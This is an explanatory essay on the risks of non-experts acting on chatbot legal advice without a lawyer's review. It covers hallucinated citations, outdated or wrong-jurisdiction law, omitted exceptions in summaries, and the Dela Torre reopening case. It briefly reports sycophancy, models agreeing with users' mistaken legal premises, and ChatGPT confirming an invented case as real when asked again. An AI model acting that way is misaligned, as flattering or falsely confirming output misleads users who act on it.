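# Legal advice from large language models without expert supervision: the arguments and the risks for non-experts

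## Legal advice, legal information and the case for expert review

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that learns from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on LLMs, and people ask these chatbots about legal problems like a letter from a landlord, a dismissal or an unpaid invoice. The typical user is a non-expert, meaning someone without legal training who has no lawyer checking the answer.

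Many lawyers think it unwise for non-experts to rely on a language model for legal help without supervision, at least when the answer concerns their own situation rather than the law in general. These lawyers believe a qualified person should check the output before the user acts on it, a step known as expert review. But lawyers cost money, and people who can consult one have less need of a chatbot. Whether the demand for review is sound depends on how often the models err, what happens to people who rely on them, and what counts as advice.

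### Where information ends and advice begins

Legal information describes the law in general terms, without applying it to anyone's situation. Legal advice is an opinion on how the law applies to one person's facts, or on what that person should do. The Indiana Supreme Court's *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice*, a guide for librarians, social workers and other non-lawyers who help the public, similarly defines advice as applying legal knowledge to another person's "specific fact pattern". Greacen's (2022) rule of thumb for court staff, in *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice*, is that they may answer questions that start with who, what, when, where or how, but should decline those that contain "should" or "whether". By his count, 38 US states and the District of Columbia have adopted policies or training based on the distinction.

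Suppose a tenant has received a notice from the landlord and asks three things about it.

A tenant who asks "What is a notice period?" is asking for information. A notice period is the time that must pass between giving notice and the notice taking effect, and this explanation is the same for every tenant. The length of the period may differ from place to place, so even this question can require knowing where the tenant lives.

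The question "Do I have to leave?" calls for advice because the answer tells one person what to do, and it may depend on the kind of tenancy, the form and date of the notice, and whether a court has made an order. The Indiana guide includes a nearly identical question, in which a tenant whose landlord wants them out tomorrow asks whether that is legal. The suggested reply explains that removing someone generally requires a formal court process, describes how a landlord starts one, and refers the tenant to a manual and to legal aid. It does not assess the tenant's particular notice, so the tenant has to work out alone how the rule applies to it.

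"What does this notice say?" is harder to classify as a request for information or advice. Copying out the date on the notice takes no legal knowledge. But Mann and Calhoun (2025), in *Giving Legal Advice Versus Providing Legal Information*, a training presentation for court staff in Arkansas, also count as advice anything that "interprets some aspect of the law". For example, a notice might read "the landlord requires possession after 30 September", and a plain-English version might read "you must be out by 30 September". The second version answers the legal question of whether the notice by itself obliges anyone to go, even though it looks like a summary.

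Legal experts also find it hard to separate legal information from legal advice when they consider chatbots. For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) held seven workshops in August 2023 with 20 lawyers, law teachers, law students and researchers. The participants looked at realistic questions from lay users and chose among seven kinds of response, from a bare warning or refusal to a recommended course of action. Most favoured the middle of the range, where the model gives relevant law or helps the user work through the question, and few wanted it to recommend actions.

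The researchers explain the preference with a scheme that law schools teach for analysing a case. Identifying the issue and stating the rule count as information, while applying the rule to the facts and drawing a conclusion count as opinion. For example, it is information that drunk driving is illegal in Washington state, but opinion that falling asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car after drinking could amount to the offence. The distinction is harder to maintain in conversation. Several participants wanted the model to ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting, because users leave out facts that matter. But choosing which facts to ask about takes legal judgment, and one participant objected, "You're starting to make the AI become your lawyer."

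The twenty participants were recruited through mailing lists and personal networks, nearly all were in the United States, and most were practising lawyers, so their views cannot settle where the line between legal information and legal advice should be. Participants who used AI more were also more open to tailored answers. In *A profession at the crossroads*, Riehl (2024) asks whether the distinction still makes sense now that LLMs exist.

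Another reason not to rely too heavily on the distinction between legal information and legal advice is that it was drawn for human helpers. Greacen proposed it to keep court staff impartial between the two sides of a case. He argued that there was no risk of misinformation when staff explained procedure, since lawyers themselves ask staff such questions. The Indiana guide does cite protection of the public as the reason for reserving advice to lawyers, but it too classifies human helpers by their role. The distinction does not guarantee that an LLM will get general statements right and individual ones wrong. A model could misstate a general rule to one user and correctly apply a different rule to the next user's case. Measurement would be needed to show that advice is the riskier of the two.

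The distinction between legal advice and legal information also fits poorly with what people want. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell discusses the study *Getting Help* and reports that people often find information alone unhelpful for their legal problems. They want advice on what to do, which chatbots frequently give.

### How a model produces an answer

An LLM writes its answer by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, or part of a word, given the text so far. After "the tenant must give the landlord written", the word "notice" is a likely choice. The Open University's *Using generative AI in relation to legal issues* (2024), a guide for the public written with the law firm Mishcon de Reya, compares the process to a very sophisticated form of predictive text. Current models often write out reasoning before they answer, but they generate it in the same way. This affects legal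 answers in several ways. A model without a search tool does not look anything up, so it may give the old version of a rule that changed after its training. Word choice is partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different days. The output can default to US law when the user doesn't name a country. The model can also hallucinate, which means presenting false or unsupported output as fact, such as an invented court decision. And it may build on a user's mistaken statement of the law instead of correcting it, which is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users.

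With retrieval, software first searches the web or a fixed collection, such as a country's statutes, and adds the passages it finds to the user's question. The model then answers from the combined text, so its answer can rest on current law and cite its source. One participant in the workshops of Cheong and colleagues saw this as the remedy for hallucination, "if you could do that reliably". However, a search can return the rule for the wrong jurisdiction or miss the exception that decides the case, and the model can misread a passage even when the search finds the right one. Retrieval also does not supply facts about the case that the user never mentioned.

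### Who checks, and when

"A lawyer was involved" can mean several things, and they differ in how much a lawyer has seen by the time the user acts.

The most demanding arrangement has a lawyer check every output. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets this standard for people who use its Claude models to advise an individual on legal rights and obligations or on a specific legal matter. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches someone who might rely on it. Garfield.Law, an English firm that uses AI to recover small business debts, began close to this standard. At launch, its co-founder Philip Young was watching all the documents the system generated on live claims, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

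Young planned to move later to what he called a "risk-based sampling approach", in which a lawyer oversees the system and reads only part of its output. Most clients would then act on text that no lawyer had read. However, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* states that named solicitors are responsible for all of the system's outputs and that the firm must carry insurance.

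English law already allows supervisors to check only a sample of human staff's work in some cases. The Court of Appeal's *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026) concerned people without a solicitor's authorisation who conduct litigation under a solicitor's supervision. The court held that some circumstances call for prior approval, while in routine work regular meetings and checking a sample of the work may be enough. Applying this to software assumes that a sample is as informative about an LLM as it is about a person. A supervisor can learn something about a clerk from reading ten letters, but ten good answers from an LLM are weaker evidence about the eleventh if a small change in a question's wording can change the answer, as The Open University warns it can.

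A lawyer may also check only the final document. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports Young's account that a lawyer checks the documents LLMs create at Garfield before the firm issues them. A non-expert can arrange something similar by drafting a letter with a chatbot and paying a solicitor to read it. The solicitor can correct the letter, but may never consider whether sending one was wise or learn what the user left out of the conversation with the chatbot.

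Nobody checks the legal advice that an ordinary chatbot gives. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid building or offering tools that give other people tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. This rule does not cover a tenant who asks about her own flat, because she is not offering a tool to anyone. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's note on the October 2025 wording, observed that users could still ask the model for legal advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes the disclaimers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as a way to shift liability to the user. Licensing rules vary by country. In England and Wales, giving legal advice needs no authorisation, according to the Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities*.

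Every user gets expert review only if an expert checks every answer. Checking a sample may improve the system over time, but it does little for a person whose answer was not sampled.

### The argument in six premises

The Open University's guide tells readers not to rely on an LLM for legal advice, or on any action it recommends, without first consulting a qualified lawyer. Written out in full, the argument for that position looks like this:

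1. LLMs make errors on questions of law.
2. Non-experts cannot tell the wrong answers from the right ones.
3. Non-experts act on the answers.
4. The harm that follows is serious or hard to undo.
5. Expert review catches enough of the errors at a bearable cost.
6. Going without the advice is not worse than acting on it unreviewed.

Therefore a non-expert should not act on an LLM's legal advice until a qualified person has checked it.

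Premises 1, 2 and 3 are empirical. Researchers can measure error rates, which differ by task and model, and whether lay readers spot the errors. The Open University's guide says hallucinations seem most believable to users without expertise, which is plausible and testable. On premise 3, the workshop participants contrasted law with medicine, where patients usually have to go through a professional to get a recommended treatment. A person with legal advice can fire an employee or file a complaint the same day. This shows how easily people could act on a bad answer, but not how often they do.

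The remaining premises mix fact with judgment. How much people lose is a matter of fact, but "serious" and "bearable" depend on who is paying and what they can afford to lose. Young directly disputes premise 5. He told Thomas that human lawyers now rarely need to adjust Garfield's work, so the human in the loop "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". He sells the product and gives no figures. Garfield also works in one narrow field under fixed procedural rules, with a rule-based program in overall control of the LLM. His claim is still worth testing, because a reviewer who almost never finds an error costs money and may stop checking carefully.

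The first five premises fit together as a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *u* the chance that the user fails to notice, *a* the chance that the user then acts on it, *H* the average loss when that happens, and *r* the share of that loss that review would prevent. Review is worth its cost *C* when

*p* × *u* × *a* × *H* × *r* > *C*

The terms on the left multiply, so if any one of them is very small, review may not be justified even when the others are large. A model that makes frequent errors does little damage if users catch them or have little to lose. Review can be justified even for a rare error if someone could lose their home because of it. *C* should include delay as well as the fee, since a deadline can pass while the user waits for an appointment.

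Someone could accept the first five premises and conclude only that expert review is worth having for those who can get it. Premise 6 is needed to justify telling people who cannot get it to disregard the chatbot's answer, because that advice assumes they are no worse off with nothing. The Indiana guide takes that view of human helpers: "No information is better than bad information." But an LLM's answers are a mixture of good and bad, and for many people the alternative is to manage alone. Greacen cites studies by the National Center for State Courts in which 76 per cent of non-family civil cases and 72 per cent of family cases in US state trial courts had at least one litigant without a lawyer. When the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield, the regulator's chief executive said that the difficulty people and small businesses have in getting legal help was a reason not to "pull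 up the drawbridge".

The six premises need not hold for all legal questions, and the conclusion may hold for some tasks but not others. In ideation, which means producing candidate issues, questions or options, a poor suggestion may do little harm if the user checks it. When a model summarises a document, the user can compare the summary with the original. Clause interpretation means deciding what a provision of a contract or statute means in law and whether it has effect, and the answer may not be clear from the text alone. Fact application, which means deciding what a rule implies for a particular set of facts, also depends on what the user thought to mention.

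### A renter who wants to leave early

An invented example, not taken from any model's output, combines these tasks. A renter in England signs a 12-month agreement in June 2026 at £1,200 a month. One clause forbids her from leaving early. After four months she wants to leave, and she has no lawyer. According to the agreement, eight months remain, or £9,600 in rent.

She could ask a chatbot to summarise the agreement, or to list her options and the questions to put to an adviser. She could also ask whether the clause binds her, or whether she can move out and what she would owe. She would owe the £9,600 only if the clause has the effect it appears to have, and she cannot find that out by reading the agreement more carefully.

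## The errors language models make on law

If a renter asks a chatbot whether she can end her tenancy early, it might cite a court decision that does not exist, state a rule that Parliament has since replaced, or state the right rule but leave out how much notice she has to give. She could discover the invented decision by searching for it, but the missing notice period is harder to discover because nothing in the answer would prompt her to look for it.

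A single error rate counts the invented decision and the missing notice period equally, although a non-expert is far more likely to catch the invented decision. The table therefore sorts errors by the check that would expose them. Its last column is a judgement about what each check involves, not a finding from experiments with non-experts.

| Error | Check that would find it | Could a non-expert do it? |
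|---|---|---|
| An invented case | Search for the name and the reference in a database of court decisions | Usually, where a free database covers the court |
| A real case misdescribed | Open the decision and compare it with the model's account | Sometimes: a wrong subject is easy to see, a distorted ruling is not |
| Repealed or superseded law | Find the current text and any later decision that changed it | Partly: current statutes are often free online, but tracing later decisions takes skill |
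| The law of another place | Work out which country's or state's law applies, then compare | Often if the answer names the place, seldom if it does not |
| A missing exception or deadline | Read the surrounding law and know what else could apply | Rarely, because every sentence in the answer may be true |
| Sound law with bad strategy | Weigh the chances, the costs and the alternatives | Rarely, because it takes experience of how such cases go |

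### Invented cases and misdescribed cases

Lawyers in the United States cite a decision by the names of the parties, the volume and page of the printed reports, the court and the year. Almost every citation has this form, so a model learns it easily. The particular numbers are harder to learn because most decisions appear only a few times in the training text. *Caveat Lector* (Mik, 2024) describes a model's knowledge of the law as word strings memorised in training, often incompletely. When the memory is incomplete, the model still produces a likely continuation, which looks just like a citation to a real case.

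If this account is right, models should do better on law that many texts repeat, and some evidence from Japan is consistent with this. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) tested o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, all older models now. Annotators checked the statutes and precedents mentioned in the models' exam answers. They marked 66.9 per cent of the mentions of precedents as hallucinations, compared with 14.8 per cent of the mentions of statutes.

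Invented cases are the crudest of several kinds of false citation. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the false citations they found in US court filings by kind. One plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case. In another dispute, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real Pennsylvania decision, for a point about defamation that it does not address. Other citations had the wrong page or a quotation that does not appear in the decision. A database search quickly shows that "Graham v. Nyquist" does not exist, but catching the misuse of *Blackwell* requires someone to read the opinion and understand what it decided.

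### The "Carr v. Gateway" citation

In April 2025 Graciela Dela Torre, who was conducting her court case without a lawyer, filed a document that cited "Carr v. Gateway, Inc., 944 F.Supp.2d 602, 609 (D.S.C. 2013)". The citation refers to a 2013 decision of the federal district court in South Carolina, which should start on page 602 of volume 944 of a series called the Federal Supplement. According to her filing, the court had refused to send a dispute over employee benefits to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge.

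Her opponent, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026), looked up the citation for *Carr v. Gateway*. In its complaint against OpenAI, which alleges that ChatGPT drafted her filings, the insurer reports that page 602 falls within a Tennessee case about unpaid overtime and page 609 within another Tennessee case, about a refused promotion. Neither case deals with arbitration. The insurer concluded that *Carr v. Gateway* was "a case and a decision that never happened".

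That conclusion goes too far. *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (Bayles, 2026) notes that *Carr v. Gateway, Inc* is a real case, and that Gateway did lose an argument about arbitration in it. Garman (2011) wrote the opinion for the Supreme Court of Illinois, and Midpage's *Carr v. Gateway, Inc* lists the correct citation.

| | As the filing described it | The real case |
|---|---|---|
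| Reference | 944 F. Supp. 2d 602 | 241 Ill. 2d 15 |
| Court | Federal district court, South Carolina | Supreme Court of Illinois |
| Year | 2013 | 2011 |
| Dispute | Employee benefits | A consumer's complaint about the speed of a computer processor |
| Why arbitration failed | Lack of "express court review" | The arbitration body named in the contract had stopped taking consumer cases |

The mechanism behind invented cases can produce this mixture too. Texts about the real case often mention "Carr", "Gateway" and "arbitration" together, so a model is likely to learn to associate them. The court, year and page number appear less often, and a model can fill them in with plausible values. The model may have described the dispute as one about employee benefits because Dela Torre's case was about them. It may have named a South Carolina court because Garman's opinion discusses a South Carolina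 decision at some length, but that is a guess.

Whether someone catches the error depends on how they check the citation. Looking up the page number reveals it at once, but someone who searches for the case name will find a real decision in which a court refused to compel arbitration, and may be reassured enough to stop there. Only reading the opinion shows that its reasoning has nothing to do with employee benefits.

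Asking the chatbot again does not verify that a case exists. When Nippon asked ChatGPT whether it was familiar with *Carr v. Gateway*, the reply was yes, with the same reference and year and a summary about an arbitration clause. The law firm Seyfarth recounts an earlier incident in which ChatGPT's output described an invented case as real and added that the cases could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases.

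A separate program with access to a case database does better at finding citation errors. Liu and colleagues built one around GPT-5 and tested it on 1,300 short texts, most of them extracts from real briefs into which they had inserted false citations. It found 84.4 per cent of the errors, but its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was only 55.0 per cent, so a user would have had to check many correct citations. It reliably caught citations to cases that do not exist, but found only 52.8 per cent of wrong page references.

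### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

If models invent cases because their memory of real ones is incomplete, the obvious remedy is retrieval. Two older studies give a rough idea of how much it helped.

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues tested four models. They drew 5,000 cases at random from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and wrote 14 kinds of question about them, from whether a case exists to what it decided. For most kinds, they could check the answers against known records. For the rest, they asked the same question twice and counted contradictions, which understates the errors because a model can repeat a wrong answer. On the questions with a known answer, ChatGPT 4 hallucinated 58 per cent of the time and Meta's Llama 2 88 per cent. The models tended to answer yes when asked whether a case existed, regardless of the case. When asked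 whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed, they did about as well as guessing.

These figures still circulate, but they are weak evidence of how chatbots perform today. The models tested are long out of date, and the test was harsh, with questions few members of the public ask, such as who wrote the majority opinion in a randomly chosen federal case.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested retrieval-based research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. They fixed a set of over 200 queries in advance and read every answer. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries, less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. The best of them, Lexis+ AI, answered 65 per cent of queries accurately.

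LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". This could mislead readers even if every link leads to a real case, because a real citation does not make the sentence next to it correct. Retrieval makes invented cases rarer, but it does much less to prevent answers that rely on outdated law, apply the law of the wrong jurisdiction or leave out something important, for reasons that Magesh and colleagues explain.

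Language models can apply law that is no longer in force. In a trial run that the researchers left out of their results, Lexis+ AI answered a question with the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. Decades of decisions and commentary still describe that test as the law, and a search for passages that resemble the question will find them. Lawyers guard against this by checking what later courts have done with a decision. A judge quoted in Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, called that check "a basic, routine matter" for a practising attorney, but a non-expert may not know that it exists.

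A language model may give a user the law of the wrong jurisdiction. Two countries, or two US states, can have rules on the same subject in almost the same words, so a search for similar text may return the wrong one. Without retrieval, a model tends towards the legal system its training text covers best. Dahl and colleagues found fewer errors on cases from more prominent jurisdictions and warned that users could get a falsely uniform picture of the law. Someone in Leeds can easily catch the error if the answer names a Californian statute, but will find it hard to catch if the answer gives California's 21-day deadline for a landlord to return a deposit without saying where it applies.

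**Missing exceptions and deadlines.** People usually write far more about a general rule than about its exceptions. Magesh and colleagues point out that a model may follow the general rule it learned in training even when the passage it retrieves contains the applicable exception. The search for relevant passages is also more likely to miss an exception that is in a different section or statute from the rule.

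Language models can also make deadlines seem stricter than they are. The researchers got an answer from Westlaw's tool stating that a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules makes its deadlines "jurisdictional", which roughly means that a court cannot excuse a late filing. The paragraph does not exist, and the Supreme Court had held the opposite about deadlines under a related provision. Someone who believed the answer might give up on a claim that a court could still hear.

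### Sound law with bad strategy

An answer can get the law right and still be bad advice, and fact-checking would not reveal the problem. The renter might ask for a firm letter to her landlord and receive one that states her rights correctly and threatens a claim. If the landlord would have let her leave if she had asked, the letter has made her position worse.

Dela Torre's dispute with Nippon includes a more serious example, if the insurer's allegations are right. She had settled her claim in January 2024, and the court had closed the case permanently. A year later she had doubts, but her lawyer told her that the case could not be reopened. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT then produced arguments for reopening it under Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Courts do sometimes reopen cases under that rule, but the judge refused, writing that her second thoughts were "not a valid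 reason to reopen this lawsuit".

Models make some of these errors because they tend to answer the question as the user puts it. Someone who asks how to reopen a case is told how, when the useful answer may be that she should not try. Sycophancy makes this worse. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, told Bayles that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people "No, you can't do that". Lawyers also know things that few texts record, such as how a particular court treats late applications or what a landlord's insurer usually pays to settle. A model can hardly learn these from its training text.

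Errors in strategy are the hardest to measure. Two good lawyers may disagree about whether to send a letter, so researchers have no agreed answer to compare the model's advice with.

### Error rates in 2026

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight retrieval systems, combining two search methods with four models. The 317 questions concerned either the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR) or a national civil code in French. They split each answer into single factual claims and counted the answer as hallucinated if even one claim was contradicted or unsupported by the reference material.

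The best system, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported claim in 20.1 per cent of its answers on the GDPR and 8.3 per cent of its answers on the civil code. Systems built on a small open model from Meta did so in up to 48.3 per cent of answers. Only between 1 and 2 per cent of the best system's individual claims were unsupported, but its average GDPR answer contained about 18 claims. In 26 of its 44 faulty answers on the two laws, only one claim was unsupported, so a reader would have to find that claim among many sound ones.

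Search quality affected how often answers contained errors. The same GPT-5 model made a faulty claim in 20.1 per cent of its GDPR answers with one search method and in 36.2 per cent with the other.

An unsupported claim is not necessarily false, so these figures need some caution. The researchers also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. For the best system on the civil code, this rate is 16.6 per cent, twice the looser rate, which is impossible if both rates use the same labels. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that errors persist.

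Models generally hallucinated less on questions written as a legal expert would ask them than on questions written from the standpoint of a citizen or an official. In a separate set of 142 questions that legal experts wrote by hand, models did badly on those that contained a false assumption. A renter who asks "How do I pay off the eight months I owe?" has assumed that she owes them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers will often include false assumptions in their questions, because they describe their problems in everyday terms and rely on popular misconceptions about the law. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

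Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models, each once the default in the free version, and checked over 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the name did not match the reference. About 25 per cent of GPT-3.5's citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

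Even the low rates add up over a document. If each of ten citations has a 6.57 per cent chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is false is about 49 per cent. At 1.23 per cent, it is about 12 per cent. In practice, false citations probably cluster in some documents, which would lower both figures.

Neither test covers every error in the table. Liu and colleagues did not count real cases cited for claims they do not support, which is why they describe their rates as a lower bound. Das and colleagues gave each system the right body of law to search, so the systems had little chance of applying another country's law, and only 3 of the 317 questions depended on place or time. They also scored only the claims an answer contained, so an answer could omit the decisive exception and still get a perfect score.

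### Is hallucination a fading problem?

An optimist could reply that these errors are temporary. False citations fell from one in four to a few in a hundred within about two years, more systems use retrieval, and models keep improving. On this view, it makes little sense to base a general rule about expert review on errors that will soon be rare.

Language models hallucinate less on legal questions than they used to. GPT-5.1's rate is roughly a quarter of GPT-3.5's, and it is misleading to quote the 58 per cent from *Large Legal Fictions* as if it described current chatbots. But the fall has not been steady. The rise between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is statistically significant (*p* = 0.001), though it concerns one company's models and one kind of task. In the Japanese exam results, o3 also hallucinated more often than the older GPT-4o. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) also states that the problem is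 not fading, but it relies on the ChatGPT figures from Liu and colleagues, so it should not count as separate evidence. The growing number of court cases with false citations does not settle whether the problem is fading, because it also reflects how many people use chatbots and how carefully judges check citations.

Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations into each document and choose less famous cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited over 500 times in other decisions, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. Less famous cases may fit the argument better, but they are harder to check.

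A falling error rate does not necessarily mean a falling risk, because the risk depends on how many errors users miss and then act on. Retrieval and better training are most effective at reducing invented cases, which are also the easiest errors to find. If invented cases become rare while omitted exceptions and bad strategy stay as common as before, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that non-experts cannot detect.

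A model that makes fewer errors can still lead users to take more mistaken actions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 answers from an old model contain 70 invented cases and 30 missing exceptions, and users notice 60 per cent of the inventions but only 10 per cent of the omissions. They miss 55 errors in total. A newer model invents only 7 cases but omits just as many exceptions. Total errors fall by 63 per cent, from 100 to 37, but the errors users miss fall by only 46 per cent, to about 30. If the better record also makes users more trusting, so that they act on 80 per cent of the errors they miss instead of 40 per cent, mistaken actions rise from 22 to about 24.

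The assumption that omissions stay constant may well be too pessimistic. A model that searches thoroughly and reasons at length could also leave out fewer exceptions, and the risk would then fall along with the error rate. Researchers could test this by giving successive models the same set of questions from non-experts, each with a known exception or deadline that decides the outcome, and counting how often the answers leave it out.

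## Summarising documents and suggesting ideas

People who distrust legal advice from chatbots often still recommend chatbots for summarising documents and suggesting ideas. CAUL OER Collective's *Practical Applications and Patterns*, a chapter of an Australian open textbook on AI in legal practice, states that LLMs "excel at summarising information", but that legal arguments and strategy generally need more human judgement.

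The usual argument for using language models to summarise documents and suggest ideas depends on errors being easy to catch before anyone acts on them, not on models making fewer errors at these tasks.

### The two safety conditions

A user can safely rely on a summary if they compare it with the whole document before acting and would recognise any difference that matters.

A suggestion is safe if someone able to judge it does so before anyone acts on it, and if the delay does little harm.

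Both conditions depend mostly on the user's situation. The same summary of a lease can be safe for a solicitor, who knows which clauses cause trouble, but unsafe for the tenant who signed the lease.

A user who asks for a summary of a statute by name, without supplying the text, may get one based on the model's training data and have nothing to compare it with. The Australian textbook gives the example of asking ChatGPT to summarise the country's Trade Marks Act 1995. The output looked like a summary, but it used American spelling and introduced a concept about infringement that the textbook counts as a hallucination.

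Other users have the document but ask for a summary to avoid reading it. Checking the summary fully takes at least as long as reading the original. A quicker method is to ask for a clause number beside each statement and look up only those clauses. This reveals statements that the document doesn't support, but not clauses that the summary leaves out.

### What a summary leaves out

Research on medical records helps explain why omissions are hard to find. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system that looks for omissions in LLM summaries of hospital stays. For each sentence in the patient's record, it estimates whether the content belongs in the summary and, separately, whether the summary contains it. A non-expert can often tell whether a summary contains something, but deciding what belongs there takes expertise. The system learned what belongs in a summary from ones that clinicians had written.

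Any renter would want a summary of her tenancy agreement to include the rent, but she might not notice if it left out a clause requiring her to send notices to the landlord's agent by post. That clause could matter a great deal when she tries to give notice.

*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) measured how much models leave out of legal summaries. It compared 12 models' summaries of the files from 100 US court cases, mostly filed in 2025, with summaries by legal experts, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date and the remedies sought. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a recall of 55.3 per cent, roughly the share of the experts' details that it included. Its precision, roughly the share of its own details that matched the experts', was 66.6 per cent. Ten of the 12 models had precision at least 10 points above recall, so their main failing was leaving things out. The models handled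 filing dates well but often missed settlements.

These were 2025 models, and even the shortest files were far longer than a typical tenancy agreement. Most models did worse as the files grew, so they may omit less from a short contract. Recall also rose by 28 points on average when a model went through the files piece by piece, looking for each checklist item. Models can therefore find much of what they leave out if someone asks for it. A renter could likewise ask whether her agreement contains a break clause, a guarantor or a rule about notices, but she would need to know which terms to ask about.

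A second chatbot asked to check a summary may not notice what has been left out. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tested whether 13 models could recognise faulty statements about Korean legal material, including faulty summaries of court decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.933 on items testing for invented content but only 0.533 on items testing for omissions. Guessing would score about 0.5 if true and false statements were equally common. In one case, a smaller model accepted a summary that correctly reported that a mortgage contract was void but omitted the evidence for that conclusion and the Supreme Court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view. Someone who read only the summary would have had little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

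Some automatic checkers ignore omissions by design. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines a checker for AI-written clinical notes that was originally instructed not to flag missing information. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) instead describes software that flags possible omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of sworn testimony for a person to verify.

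A summary can include the right rule but omit the words that limit it. The *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025 by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, includes an example. Lawyers and four AI tools each wrote a one-paragraph summary of a US rule that requires investment advisers to report suspicious transactions of at least $5,000. Only one of the tools gave a complete answer. The other tools commonly left out the $5,000 threshold, as did the lawyers, whose answer was otherwise detailed. A reader could conclude that advisers must report suspicious transactions of any size.

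Lawyers sometimes leave out caveats that AI tools include. When Vals asked whether a contract could be terminated for breach, the lawyers correctly answered yes, but they didn't mention that the party in breach sometimes had a period to fix the breach. All the AI tools mentioned it.

Qualifications are especially easy to lose when a document spreads them over several places. Vals asked the tools to extract all the warranty disclaimers from a contract. The contract had three, and every tool found at least one, but none found all three. A user who checked the extracted text against the contract would have found it accurate and might not have looked for the missing clauses.

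### Summarising a lawyer's advice

Some people use a chatbot to summarise advice they have already bought from a lawyer. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell argues in *LLMs Make Legal Advice Lossy* that the summary removes choices he made on purpose when writing the advice. This use can seem the safest because an expert wrote the original and the client has a copy.

Mitchell's advice is already a summary. He rarely copies statutes or court opinions into his messages, and instead looks for the shortest general statement that is enough for the client's decision. He considers choosing how much detail to include one of the most important parts of the work. A client who pastes the message into a chatbot gets a "silent veto" over that choice, and Mitchell thinks time pressure and the habit of short messages push clients towards too little detail.

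His example is the rule that authors own the copyright in their works. This states the law fairly but is dangerous to tell a business client, because the rights usually end up with an employer or a customer, either by law or through a contract. Even that more practical version has exceptions, such as the right of some creators to end old deals after 35 years, which can be trivial or critical depending on the client. If Mitchell mentions this right because a client needs to know about it, and the chatbot leaves it out to save space, the client can't tell that a lawyer had thought it worth including.

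Mitchell prefers plain English, but he also deliberately teaches clients a few terms, such as "right of first refusal", that they will meet again when they deal with other people. A chatbot's summary may replace such a term with a paraphrase. The client may then misunderstand a later message, and Mitchell won't know why, because nobody told him about the summary.

His evidence comes from his own practice and includes no figures, and he is less sure that he can spot the rewording than the lost detail. But his argument shows a gap in expert review, because the client acts on a text that no lawyer has seen, even though a lawyer has checked every word of the original advice.

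A client who gives up halfway through a long email also misses the qualifications. Mitchell accepts part of this objection. He thinks he should write more plainly and briefly, and that clients should tell him when they use a chatbot. Rewording may also help. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) found that readers understood expert texts better after an LLM had simplified them with as little loss of content as possible. So a client who struggles with a letter may do better to ask for the same content in plainer words than for a shorter version.

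Readers' sense that they have understood a summary is a poor test of its quality. A summary that leaves out a difficult exception may well feel clearer than one that includes it. In *Signed, Sealed,... Confused*, Soneji, Panda and colleagues (2025) surveyed people about short plain-language statements of what websites' terms of service contain. Most said they understood the statements, but the survey did not test whether they did.

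### Questions for a lawyer and claims for a court

How much harm a bad idea does depends on who sees it next. Suppose a chatbot gives a renter ten questions to take to a solicitor, and eight are pointless. If the solicitor charges £240 an hour and spends two minutes dismissing each one, the bad questions cost her £64. That is a real cost, but a small one if either of the other two questions uncovers something she had missed.

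Now suppose the chatbot suggests that she sue her landlord, and she files the claim herself. The first people able to judge the idea are the landlord's lawyer and the court. By then she has paid a fee and started a dispute, so their judgement comes too late to protect her from a bad suggestion. Similarly, if Nippon's account is right, no lawyer assessed ChatGPT's arguments before Dela Torre put them to a judge in her attempt to reopen her settled case.

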